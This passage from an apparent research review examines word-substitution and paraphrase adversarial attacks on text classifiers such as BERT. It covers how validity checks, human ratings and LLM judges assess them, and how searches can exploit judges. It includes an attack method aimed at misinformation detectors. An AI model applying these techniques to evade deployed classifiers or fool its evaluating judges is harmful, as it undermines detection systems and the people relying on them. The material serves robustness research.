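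Stricter checks can have much less effect on other kinds of attack. In *From Insight to Exploit*, language models write the altered texts and score their similarity to the original. Raising the required score from 5 to 7 barely changed the attack's success rate, though according to the paper, still higher thresholds would probably make the attack harder.

### Requiring only that the label survive

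*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) ran five attacks as published, then recounted their successes under stricter checks. An altered text counted only if GPT-4 judged that the correct label had stayed the same and a separate classifier, trained to recognise altered texts, failed to detect it. On the MNLI dataset, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL fell from 94.9% to 6%.

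This fall looks like TFAdjusted's result, but most of it probably comes from the detector, whose task was unusually easy because it was trained on TextFooler's own examples. TextFooler and two other attacks changed the correct label on about 40% of inputs, averaged over 19 victim models. Subtracting 40 points from TextFooler's 94.9% success rate would leave roughly 55%. On AG News, the correct label changed on only 11% to 32% of inputs. These figures are rough because they rely on GPT-4's judgments, which were wrong an estimated 10% to 20% of the time and covered 100 examples per dataset.

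Even so, TextFooler seems to succeed much more often when its examples must preserve only the label than when they must preserve the meaning. This fits the human studies, in which readers usually gave reviews altered by TextFooler their original label but doubted that the meaning was the same. TFAdjusted's low success rate is therefore weak evidence that few label-preserving examples exist.

### Why TextFooler seemed better than GeneticAttack

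Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues did for GeneticAttack. The two attacks use different search methods and different constraints, so the higher rate could come from either or both.

Morris and colleagues ran the search methods from GeneticAttack and TextFooler under the same constraints. GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often under both TextFooler's constraints and TFAdjusted's stricter ones. Under the stricter constraints, it succeeded on 12.0% of the short film reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search. The ratings for preserved meaning were almost the same (4.11 and 4.06), as was the share of words changed. TextFooler's apparent lead therefore came from its looser constraints. Its search is much faster, though, using 27 queries per review under the stricter constraints compared with 4,432 for the genetic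 search.

Other comparisons found larger differences between searches. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave every search the same five candidate replacements for each word, taken from HowNet and ranked by word-vector similarity. Each search could change less than 25% of the words. Their own search keeps several promising versions of the text at each step and looks ahead to choose the next word to replace. The table compares TextFooler's search with the most successful alternative in each study, with BERT as the target throughout.

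| Study | Texts | TextFooler's search | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, TFAdjusted's constraints | Short film reviews | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| Yoo and colleagues, word cosine at least 0.9 | SNLI | 18.5% | 20.1% |
| Yoo and colleagues, word cosine at least 0.9 | Short film reviews | 17.0% | 21.8% |
| Yoo and colleagues, word cosine at least 0.9 | Yelp | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Short film reviews | 33.8% | 65.0% |
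| Yang and colleagues | SNLI | 63.6% | 84.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | IMDB | 71.4% | 89.9% |

The choice of search method matters less when strict constraints permit few word swaps. In Yoo and colleagues' strict setting, three different methods all had the same success rate on the short reviews, 21.8%, although one used 175 queries per successful attack and another used 2,413. They had probably found nearly every review that the permitted swaps could break. On the longer Yelp reviews, the search that used the most queries still succeeded more often than the others, so a search using fewer would have missed some adversarial examples. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), which reran part of this comparison on short texts with the same 0.9 thresholds, concludes that simple heuristics are enough. That seems right for short texts and strict thresholds, but Yang and colleagues' results are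 a good reason not to assume it holds elsewhere.

### From a failed attack to a robust model

TFAdjusted tries very few rewordings of each review. It makes 27 queries per short review, and on a review of average length, up to 20 of them can go to the first step, which deletes words one at a time to rank them. That leaves roughly ten rewordings, many of which probably change only the form of a word, as they did on AG News. Classifying ten near-copies of a review correctly is a fairly easy test for a model.

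The thresholds also exclude examples that many readers would accept. In one of the ten printed attempts, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. The swap is not a perfect paraphrase, but the review is no more favourable overall, and the reviewer still advises some people to stay away. TFAdjusted failed on this review, so its constraints must have rejected the swap.

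A simple calculation gives a sense of how much such rejections could hide. Suppose a review has $k$ valid rewordings that fool the model, and the checks accept each of them with probability 0.1, independently of the others. An attack with a perfect search then succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.9^k$$

which is 10% for one valid rewording, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. A success rate of 10.6% would be compatible with nearly every review having one valid adversarial example. It would not be compatible with most reviews having twenty. In practice the acceptances are not independent, since a check that rejects a pair of words rejects most rewordings that use it, so even more examples could be hidden.

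Attacks also miss examples when their search is incomplete. Yang and colleagues tried every combination of up to four swaps on 200 short film reviews. At least one combination fooled BERT on 67.5% of the reviews, about twice the share for which TextFooler's search had found one. The comparison is approximate because four swaps exceed the 25% limit in the shortest reviews. They argue that an attack's success or failure at finding an example does not reflect how well a model resists all possible changes. No human checked these swaps, so the result shows how much a search can miss but not how many valid examples exist.

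The number of queries matters for the same reason. In *LBA*, TextFooler's success against BERT on one dataset rose from 13.7% to 51.9% and then 73.2% as the query limit increased. If a paper did not mention the limit, readers could easily mistake the 13.7% rate for robustness. Better guidance also helps attacks on newer models. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) prompted two language models to rate their confidence and used the ratings to guide word swaps. This attack beat an earlier one while using fewer queries.

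TFAdjusted's success rate can also be too high, because some of its successes are invalid. A set of texts with an average rating of about 4 can include some that people would reject, and the attack produced ungrammatical phrases such as "Recall Voted" on AG News. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, human checks lowered TFAdjusted's success rate by at most 2.4 points. The paper treats this as a small drop, but because no success rate was above 12%, a 2.4-point drop removes at least a fifth of the successes in that test. The share of inputs that have a valid adversarial example could therefore be higher or lower than TFAdjusted's success rate.

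Morris and colleagues' conclusion that models are "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks" fits this evidence well, and they explicitly leave open how BERT would handle whole-sentence paraphrases that preserve meaning and grammar. The title of Hauser and colleagues' paper, *BERT is Robust!*, claims more than the data support, but the claim in the text, that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest, is more defensible. An attacker who can try several reviews may still succeed against a relatively robust model. If TFAdjusted succeeds on 10.6% of reviews, an attacker with ten different reviews has about a 67% chance that at least one works, assuming the attempts are independent.

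## Can language models check validity better?

Language models can detect changes in meaning better than cosine thresholds can, and attacks that use one during the search seem to find many more valid examples. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to check meaning during the search. With it, attacks on short film reviews had about eleven times as many confirmed successes as with a strict USE threshold. But GPT-4 both labelled the training data and confirmed the successes, and later research found that language models accept more bad texts than their high agreement with people suggests.

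### Five attacks, checked by people and by GPT-4

Zhou and colleagues began with a pilot study of five attacks. They discarded every success in which the attack had changed the text's meaning, once according to human judges and once according to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The last two columns give the success rates after these exclusions.

| Attack | BERTScore | Reported success | Valid by human judgement | Valid by GPT-4 |
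|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 95.1 | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| TextFooler | 96.0 | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| GeneticAttack (faster version) | 95.3 | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| PWWS | 94.7 | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| A2T | 95.7 | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |

BERTScore says almost nothing about which attacks are valid. TextFooler has the highest average and the second-lowest success rate after the human check.

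By these figures, about 18% of TextFooler's successes and 12% of BAE's are valid. Both rates are low, but well above the 4% and 1% that Hauser and colleagues estimated from ratings of single swaps. Zhou and colleagues' judges scored whole texts, so the earlier estimates were probably too pessimistic, although the two studies also used different texts and standards of validity. These judges were five of the paper's authors, working from the same instructions as GPT-4, so outside readers might have scored the texts differently.

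GPT-4's totals are all within 6.5 points of the human totals, but GPT-4 and the judges may not have accepted the same texts. The PWWS totals, 29.0% and 29.1%, could in principle come from quite different examples.

### A small model trained on GPT-4's scores

Asking GPT-4 about every candidate would be slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate it. They ran TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack against BERT on 15,300 texts from five datasets, and the attacks succeeded on 13,797. GPT-4 received each original text and its altered version, with the changed words marked. It wrote an analysis of at most 50 words and then a score from 1 (completely different meaning) to 5 (identical meaning).

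They trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on these pairs. It learned to write a reason before giving a score, because reasoning first tends to make the score more accurate. The reason also lets a person see what the checker flagged. About 79% of the pairs came from two sets of short film reviews and only 198 from IMDB, so the checker was trained on few long texts.

The scored examples that Zhou and colleagues print give a sense of the scale:

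- Changing "true star" to "unfeigned star" gets a 5. Hardly anyone would write "unfeigned star", but the score measures meaning and not naturalness.
- Changing "a solid job" to "a solid labor" gets a 4.
- Changing "far more witty than it is wise" to "not more funny than it is wise" gets a 3, although the new version denies the comparison that the reviewer made.

The last example is worrying because the checker gave its best results with a threshold of 3.

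### Agreement with people

Zhou and colleagues measured how often the scores matched exactly and how often they differed by at most one point.

| Scores compared | Exactly the same | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people | 72% | 99% |
| Small checker and people | 86% | 99% |
| Small checker and GPT-4 | 66% | 97% |

The small checker agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did, even though it was trained on GPT-4's scores. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its specialised training. Another possible reason is that they ran GPT-4 at a setting that adds randomness to its answers, and training on thousands of scores would average out some of that randomness.

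They conclude from the 99% that the score is highly credible, but agreement within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale. Two people choosing scores at random would pass it 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible combinations). Giving every text the same score can do much better when most texts deserve low scores. On short film reviews, the checker gave a 1 to 46% of TextFooler's successes against BERT and a 2 to another 37%, so a program that always answered 2 would be within one point of the checker on at least 83% of them.

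A one-point difference in score can also decide whether an attack counts as a success. If people give a text 2 and the checker gives it 3, a threshold of 3 accepts an invalid example, but the lenient measure counts the two scores as agreeing. Zhou and colleagues reply that users can tune the threshold, but the problem remains because any threshold separates two neighbouring scores. Neither measure gives the share of accepted texts that people would reject, which would be the most useful number.

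The exact matches are better evidence, and 72% is good for this kind of scale, because a judge can't agree with people much more consistently than they agree with each other. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, human annotators gave the same score only 51% of the time and came within one point 79% of the time. People may agree even less about synonym swaps. The annotators in *Say It Another Way* (2025) had low agreement on whether such swaps made acceptable paraphrases, and most of the disagreements there were about whether a sentence sounded natural.

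Researchers still rely on the lenient measure, agreement within one point. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) reports that a model judging whether answers are equivalent agreed with humans exactly in 66% of cases and within one point in 91%, and calls the model a robust proxy for human judgement.

### Using the score during the search

An attack can apply the checker after the search or during it, as with a cosine threshold. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, TextFooler alone changed "This is the greatest movie ever" to "This is the worst movie ever". With the checker applied during the search, it succeeded by replacing "greatest" with "noblest" instead.

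The attacks succeeded far more often when the checker guided the search than when it only filtered the results afterwards. On short film reviews, with a threshold of 3, TextFooler's success rate against BERT was 58.0% with guidance and 16.0% with filtering. For BAE, the rates were 54.0% and 4.9%. The same checker determined which examples counted as valid, so these figures alone can't show that the extra examples are good.

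Zhou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 check the results again. The table gives averages over A2T, BAE, PWWS and TextFooler on short film reviews.

| Check during the search | Reported success | Confirmed by GPT-4 | Share of successes confirmed | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack's own checks | 86.2% | 25.6% | 30% | 2.9 |
| USE at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% | 50% | 3.4 |
| USE at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 74% | 7.3 |
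| BERTScore at least 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% | 40% | 8.1 |
| New score at least 2 | 74.1% | 27.1% | 37% | 26.7 |
| New score at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 72% | 34.1 |
| New score at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 81% | 64.9 |

GPT-4 confirmed about the same share of successes with USE at 0.95 (74%) as with the new score at 3 (72%), so the two checks let through similar proportions of bad text. But the attacks' confirmed success rate was 37.8% with the new score and 3.5% with USE. The strict USE threshold apparently rejected most of the good rewordings along with the bad ones.

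Using the new score instead of the attacks' own, looser checks also raised confirmed success from 25.6% to 37.8%, because the attacks stopped less often at an invalid example. Poor checks therefore partly explain the low success rates of tightly constrained attacks, and BERT is probably less robust to valid synonym swaps than those rates suggest.

The improvement makes attacks slower because the checker writes a reason for every candidate it scores. With a threshold of 3, a successful attack took 34.1 seconds on average, about twelve times as long as with the attacks' own checks.

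A bigger weakness is that Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 both to train the checker and to confirm its results. If GPT-4 tends to miss a certain kind of change, the checker probably learned to miss it too, and GPT-4 would then confirm the examples the checker let through. They report no human ratings for the texts the checker helped to find. The human judges in the pilot rated texts from ordinary attacks, which had not been selected to pass a model trained on GPT-4's scores.

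Some of the new texts are clearly bad. In an example meant to illustrate the improvement, the checker let BAE change "it really wasn't worth seeing" to "it almost wasn't needed seeing", which is ungrammatical and means something else.

The checker's scores are also partly random, because Zhou and colleagues ran it at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied. This may help explain an odd result on IMDB, where BAE succeeded on 47.9% of reviews with a threshold of 3 but on 57.5% with the stricter threshold of 4. Every text that scores at least 4 also scores at least 3, so a complete search with consistent scores could never do better under the stricter threshold. An incomplete search can, even with consistent scores, because rejecting a word changes which texts it tries next.

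### How often newer judges accept bad texts

Newer studies usually report that LLM judges agree with people more than 90% of the time. When most of the texts are valid, a judge can agree that often and still accept many of the invalid ones.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to test label preservation, that is, whether typos, deleted words and similar changes left the correct answer to a question the same. GPT-5 agreed with expert annotators 94.0% of the time, more than the experts agreed with each other (89.2%), and it flagged only 5 of 2,400 altered questions. If it flagged a similarly small share of the questions that the experts labelled, nearly all of the 6% disagreement came from changes that an expert flagged and GPT-5 accepted. The true share of damaged questions could then be several per cent instead of 0.2%, which is still small and probably doesn't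 matter much for a benchmark of random typos.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) shows the same problem more directly for grammar. The study used 348 pairs of English sentences in which one sentence was supposed to be more acceptable. About 20 people had judged each pair, and for 19 pairs no majority supported the intended answer. When asked to choose the better sentence, three recent models agreed with the majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the unsupported pairs, compared with 47% for a single person.

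A program that always gave the benchmark's answer would agree on about 94.5% of the pairs but catch none of the bad ones. The English result is based on only 19 bad pairs. The gap was smaller in Quebec French, where the models caught 38% to 46% of the 112 bad pairs and one person caught 50%.

Asking the models to rate each English sentence separately raised the share of bad pairs they caught to between 38% and 52%, but they also wrongly flagged many more good pairs.

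The share of accepted texts that are valid also depends on the share that were valid before filtering. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two judges on edits that people had written to change a review's sentiment about food or service. According to human labels, 83% of all the edits had worked, compared with 94% of those that passed a combined rule. The rule rejected 84% of the failed edits, but also half of the successful ones.

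Now suppose that a judge with the same error rates checked TextFooler's successes, of which only about 18% were valid in Zhou and colleagues' pilot. The shares of accepted texts that are valid in the two cases are

$$\frac{0.83 \times 0.50}{0.83 \times 0.50 + 0.17 \times 0.16} = 94\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.18 \times 0.50}{0.18 \times 0.50 + 0.82 \times 0.16} = 41\%$$

The error rates would not carry over exactly, since the two judging tasks are different. But a judge that works very well on careful human edits could still accept more invalid than valid examples from an attack.

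Attacks on large language models now also use judges. *SECA* (2025) uses one to require that each text follow from the other (mutual entailment). Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) audited such a judge in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, and two annotators rejected about 11% and 19% of the pairs it had accepted.

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct the totals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains the method. Let $q_1$ be the share of valid texts that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of invalid texts that it rejects. If $\theta$ is the true share of valid texts, the judge accepts a share

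$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of valid examples ($q_1 = 0.9$) and rejects 70% of invalid ones ($q_0 = 0.7$). If it accepts 42% of an attack's successes, these rates imply that only 20% are valid, since it would accept 30% even if none were. This correction gives a better estimate of how many successes are valid, but it doesn't identify which ones are invalid.

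### Small edits and full rewrites

Language models detect a changed meaning more easily in a small edit than in a full rewrite. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) introduced changes such as replacing "some streams" with "all streams" in 80 passages and asked four models whether the meaning had stayed the same. The table gives the share of changes that each model wrongly approved.

| Model | Change on its own | Change inside a full rewrite | With a checklist |
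|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| Second | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Third | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Fourth | 1% | 35% | 0% |

These results are fairly encouraging for checking synonym attacks, which change only single words. The best models approved almost none of the isolated changes, although each passage contained one planted edit rather than several loose synonyms. The results are much worse for attacks that paraphrase whole sentences, because the judge must separate one real change from many harmless ones. A checklist seems to help a lot, and it takes far fewer resources than training a new judge.

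### Can a search exploit the judge?

The error rates above come mostly from texts that were not optimised to pass the judge. An attack that searches for texts the judge will accept can raise these rates, as it does with cosine thresholds. With a threshold of 3, GPT-4 rejected 28% of the texts that Zhou and colleagues' checker had accepted, even though the two models' scores had been within one point of each other 97% of the time.

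In mathematics, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that the more attempts a problem needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution, the more often that solution was wrong. LLM judges also underestimated how often accepted solutions were wrong, compared with human experts. If the same holds for paraphrases, GPT-4's 37.8% is too high.

Zhou and colleagues' data fit this pattern. When TextFooler attacked short film reviews, 95% of the examples that scored at least 3 were found within 152 queries, and longer searches mostly ended in low scores. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of queries. But long searches also tend to change more words, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the search had found mistakes in a check.

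Adding more judges has limited benefit. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tests a strict rule that keeps a paraphrase only if every judge accepts it. This rule works best when the judges make different mistakes, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers used in training, finds that the errors of LLM judges are strongly correlated, and that nine leading judges are worth about two independent votes. The review also finds that attackers can often exploit cases where a model wrongly accepts an answer.

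The closest evidence on attacks comes from a different task, judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that had agreed well with people on ordinary test sets became unreliable on replies from attacked models, and that much of the reported success of some attacks came from the judges' mistakes. Judging equivalence may be easier because the judge can compare both texts. But the finding is a strong reason to have people check a sample of each attack's final output instead of relying on agreement measured on other texts.

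Judges can also make attacks look weaker than they are by rejecting valid adversarial examples. Tang and Qu found that the sentence pairs their main LLM filter wrongly flagged were unusually hard for other language models. Ten open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on these pairs than on pairs the filter accepted, although most people had supported the intended answer in both groups. If judges of meaning behave the same way, a rewording that misleads the victim model may also mislead the judge, which would then reject the rewording even though it is valid.

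## Do valid attacks on text classifiers exist beyond automatic synonym swaps?

Valid attacks on text classifiers exist, and some are as simple as replacing "movie" with "film". How common they are depends on how validity is judged. Most studies asked readers only to label the text, and few asked whether the altered text kept its original meaning.

### Word swaps by people

If automatic attacks fail because machines choose bad words, people should do better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested this with 43 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers could replace single words in IMDB reviews, but not add or delete any. After each change, a website showed them a RoBERTa classifier's new prediction and highlighted the words that mattered most to it.

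In a practice round with no rules about meaning or grammar, the workers fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews. When they had to preserve both, they fooled it on 83 of 170 reviews (48.8%). Three or four other people then rated the sentiment of each altered review, and 58% of the successful ones had kept the original sentiment. So at most 48 of the 170 reviews (28%) both fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment. TextFooler succeeded on 99.4% of the same reviews, and 93% of its successes kept the sentiment.

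The workers' failed attempts kept the sentiment 90% of the time. The same people wrote the successful and failed attempts under the same instructions, so the successful ones probably kept it less often because the classifier was more likely to change its answer when the sentiment had changed. Automatic searches also tend to select texts whose sentiment has changed.

This doesn't show that people are worse at choosing words. They needed an average of 10.9 queries for each successful example that kept the sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for PSO. Mozes and colleagues warn that comparing success rates may mislead, since nobody can ask a worker to try thousands of versions.

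One worker changed "dullest movies" to "simplest movies" and "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind". The classifier's prediction switched to positive, but raters still found the review clearly negative and almost as natural as the original (4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.5). However, "simplest" is not a synonym of "dullest", and the raters judged only sentiment and naturalness. The study therefore shows that people can write fairly natural examples that keep the original label, but not that these examples keep the original meaning.

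### Paraphrases and rewriting rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, did check whether their attacks preserved meaning. Their method produces paraphrases by translating a sentence into French or Portuguese and back, and keeps those that change the victim model's answer. It then looks for simple replacement rules that cause the same error in many sentences. The table lists some of these rules and the share of previously correct answers each made wrong.

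| Task | Rule | Answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | "movie" to "film" | 2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | "is" to "was" | 4% |
| Questions about images | "color" to "colour" | 2.2% |
| Questions about images | "What" to "Which" before a noun | 3.9% |
| Questions about a paragraph | "?" to "??" | 3% |

For the human test, Ribeiro and colleagues used 100 review sentences and 100 questions about images, all of which the models had got right. At least ten workers rated each paraphrase against its original from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning), and a paraphrase counted as equivalent if its median rating was at least 4. The automatic method found an equivalent paraphrase that fooled the model for 26% of the review sentences and 36% of the questions. When workers chose from the method's five best candidates, the rates rose to 33% and 45%. Workers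 who wrote their own paraphrases, with ten attempts each, succeeded on 25% and 34%.

This is strong evidence that meaning-preserving attacks exist, because many people judged the whole text and answered a direct question about its meaning. The rates are also well above the 5% to 15% for tightened synonym attacks on BERT, but the victim models were much weaker than BERT. The sentiment classifier got 22.1% of unaltered validation reviews wrong, and the image model got 44.4% of its questions wrong, so we can't infer much from these rates about how often BERT would fail.

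People can check a rule more easily than thousands of separate examples. Experts accepted an average of 17.3 out of 20 rules for sentiment, but only 8.7 out of 20 for questions about images. At least 20 of them accepted every sentiment and image rule in the table. Even so, replacing "is" with "was" changes the tense, so it preserves the label better than the exact meaning. Replacing "movie" with "film" is a safer example because it keeps the meaning and grammar, changes very little text and would make nobody suspicious. So at least one valid adversarial example exists for that classifier.

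### What human filtering left in AdvGLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvGLUE, a test set of adversarial examples that people have checked. It is built from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks cover sentiment, duplicate questions and whether one text follows from or answers another.

They ran automatic attacks against three models (BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTas) and kept only examples that fooled all three. For word-level attacks, they also discarded examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Five trained crowd workers then did the original task on each remaining example. They kept an example if at least four of the workers chose the original label.

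The table compares TextFooler with TextBugger, an attack that misspells important words. "After" counts only the successes that survived both rounds of filtering.

| Task | TextFooler before | TextFooler after | TextBugger before | TextBugger after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 95.4% | 9.0% | 88.1% | 8.9% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 61.5% | 1.6% | 69.4% | 8.9% |
| RTE (entailment) | 75.7% | 8.1% | 85.9% | 10.0% |
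| QNLI (does the text answer the question?) | 67.0% | 2.9% | 82.5% | 5.9% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 48.6% | 1.7% | 57.9% | 5.9% |

Wang and colleagues' own breakdown doesn't support their summary that around 90% of examples change the meaning or mislead people. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples, mostly before anyone had read them, and an example removed because it fooled BERT but not RoBERTa can still be valid. Of the examples that people read, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed, leaving about 30% to 50% that passed.

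Even that range may be too low for the attacks as a whole. If an edit turns a positive review into a negative one, all three models should change their answer, so requiring an example to fool all three tends to keep invalid examples. But the 15% limit removes some of the most heavily damaged texts.

Models did badly on the remaining examples. DeBERTa, the best of those tested in 2021, averaged 60.9% on AdvGLUE and 92.7% on ordinary GLUE. Part of this gap comes from difficult questions that people wrote from scratch, including one group on which DeBERTa got 22.8% right. On the TextFooler examples that survived filtering, it got 65.1% right. DeBERTa wasn't used to select the examples, so its errors on the other 35% are good evidence that label-preserving synonym attacks can carry over from one model to another. Every example had already fooled three models, so the 35% doesn't measure how often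 the attack succeeds on ordinary inputs.

### Later models on AdvGLUE

Newer models score higher. In the results from *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the average over the five AdvGLUE tasks is about 85% for Gemini 3, 79% for GPT-5, 72% for Claude-4.5 and 71% for GPT-4o. The paper's published robustness scores are lower, at 77.2 for Gemini 3 and 71.6 for GPT-5, because they also include AdvGLUE++, a second, much larger test.

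A score of 85% may be close to what one careful reader would get. On the filtered examples, a single worker's answer matched the majority's 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. These rates are inflated because an example was kept only if at least four of its five workers agreed.

The comparison with 2021 is also rough. As *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) explains, the full test set isn't public, so later studies use the smaller development set. An earlier report on the same platform, also called *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), lists 576 AdvGLUE examples, while the hidden test set has 4,978. The public examples have been available since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them.

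A model can get an altered text wrong for reasons other than the alteration. *DecodingTrust* (2023) also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the unaltered texts, which separates ordinary mistakes from those the attack caused. Without that baseline, a robustness score can be very misleading. Deniz and colleagues give one small distilled model a score of 2.6, although guessing would get a third to a half of such questions right, so the model probably failed to give usable answers at all.

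A high score is also weak evidence that a model would resist new attacks. The machine-made examples target BERT-like models, and an attacker who searched against GPT-5 directly might find new ones that fool it.

### Attacks that change one word

Many successful attacks change only one word. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) found this in 49% of TextFooler's successes on short film reviews and 17% on AG News. Some words also recur across successful attacks. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology.

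They measure how dangerous each word is. For a word $w$, $\kappa(w)$ is the share of correctly classified texts in which putting $w$ in place of some other word changes the prediction. If the vocabulary $V$ contains $|V|$ words, the classifier's robustness is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

For a vocabulary of two words with $\kappa$ values of 0.1 and 0.3, $\rho$ would be 0.8.

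Testing every vocabulary word in every position took 197 GPU hours for a BERT news classifier. For an average news item, 90.9% of the words could not change the prediction in any position ($\rho = 90.9\%$). The vocabulary has about 30,000 words, so around 2,700 of them could. For film reviews, $\rho$ was 83.8%.

These figures include invalid changes, because neither $\kappa$ nor $\rho$ accounts for meaning or fluency. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a short review should change the prediction, but that change lowers $\rho$. A perfect $\rho$ would therefore be a bad sign, because the classifier would be ignoring every one-word change, including those that reverse the verdict.

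The attack itself tries only the 50 words with the highest $\kappa$, in different positions, and picks the successful version with the best combination of sentence similarity and fluency. Against BERT, it succeeded on 82.7% of news items and 93.5% of short film reviews, counting only texts with a USE similarity above 0.8. Human annotators then judged samples from three attacks.

| Texts | Attack | Label kept | Similarity (1 to 5) | Fluency (1 to 5) |
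|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | TextFooler | 80% | 3.40 | 3.41 |
| News | CLARE | 82% | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| News | Single word | 87% | 3.47 | 3.39 |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 69% | 3.93 | 3.47 |
| Film reviews | CLARE | 83% | 3.96 | 3.41 |
| Film reviews | Single word | 93% | 4.02 | 3.48 |

If the samples are representative, the attack finds a label-preserving example for about 72% of news items and 87% of film reviews. The evidence that it preserves meaning is much weaker. Annotators rated its examples 4.02 for similarity, but they gave even TextFooler 3.93, and people tend to rate similarity more generously than preserved meaning.

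### Attacks written by language models

Language models can rephrase several words at once, which synonym attacks can't. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) used this ability to attack classifiers that detect propaganda, false claims, rumours and highly partisan news.

The TREPAT attack first prompts a language model to rewrite part of the text, for instance in a more informal style. It then splits the rewrite into separate edits, such as "rise of" to "surge in" and "is resulting in" to "has caused". It applies these edits to the original one at a time, keeping the five most promising versions at each step, until the classifier's answer changes. Using only some of the edits keeps the result closer to the original than a full rewrite would. The attack could make only 50 queries per text, to imitate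 the limits on a social media account.

Two linguists compared 350 of its successful attacks with those of the best competing attack, usually a version of BERT-Attack, and chose which preserved the meaning better and which read more naturally. The success rates below are for attacks on BERT.

| Task | TREPAT succeeds | BERT-Attack succeeds | TREPAT preferred for meaning | TREPAT preferred for naturalness |
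|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 38.7% | 34.6% | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| Fact-checking | 44.4% | 30.9% | 65.8% | 40.5% |
| Rumours | 14.2% | 5.3% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Partisan news | 18.5% | 0% | 75.0% | 59.4% |

The linguists clearly preferred TREPAT on meaning, but we can't tell from this how many of its examples are valid. BERT-Attack was also a weak competitor, since Hauser and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of its successes preserve meaning. In one pair, BERT-Attack replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward", while TREPAT changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data". TREPAT also makes mistakes, such as "belief beliefs", and its language models often replace crude wording with euphemisms that don't suit the text.

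The method probably produces some valid examples, but counting them would require people to judge each text against its original rather than against another attack's output.

### Misspellings and wrong inflections

A misspelling breaks the rules of the language but often leaves the meaning clear, because readers can work out the intended word. They can't do that when an attack substitutes a different real word. Before filtering in AdvGLUE, workers agreed more about the sentiment of TextBugger's examples (0.50) than TextFooler's (0.20), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. TextBugger also had more successful attacks left after filtering on every task except sentiment, where the two were almost equal.

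Attacks that misspell words are easier to defend against, though. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) attributes the falling interest in them to defences that recognise misspellings. It still argues for returning to these attacks, as a practical way to make changes readers barely notice.

Tightened synonym attacks produced wrong inflections, such as "Recall Voted", which count as failed attacks if the text must be grammatical but not if readers only need to understand it. In *It's Morphin' Time!*, Tan and colleagues (2020) deliberately use wrong inflections to expose discrimination against people whose English differs from the standard. Many people write this way without meaning to deceive, so a classifier that fails on their text has a real problem, even though the grammar constraint would exclude such text.

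### Changes that nobody can see

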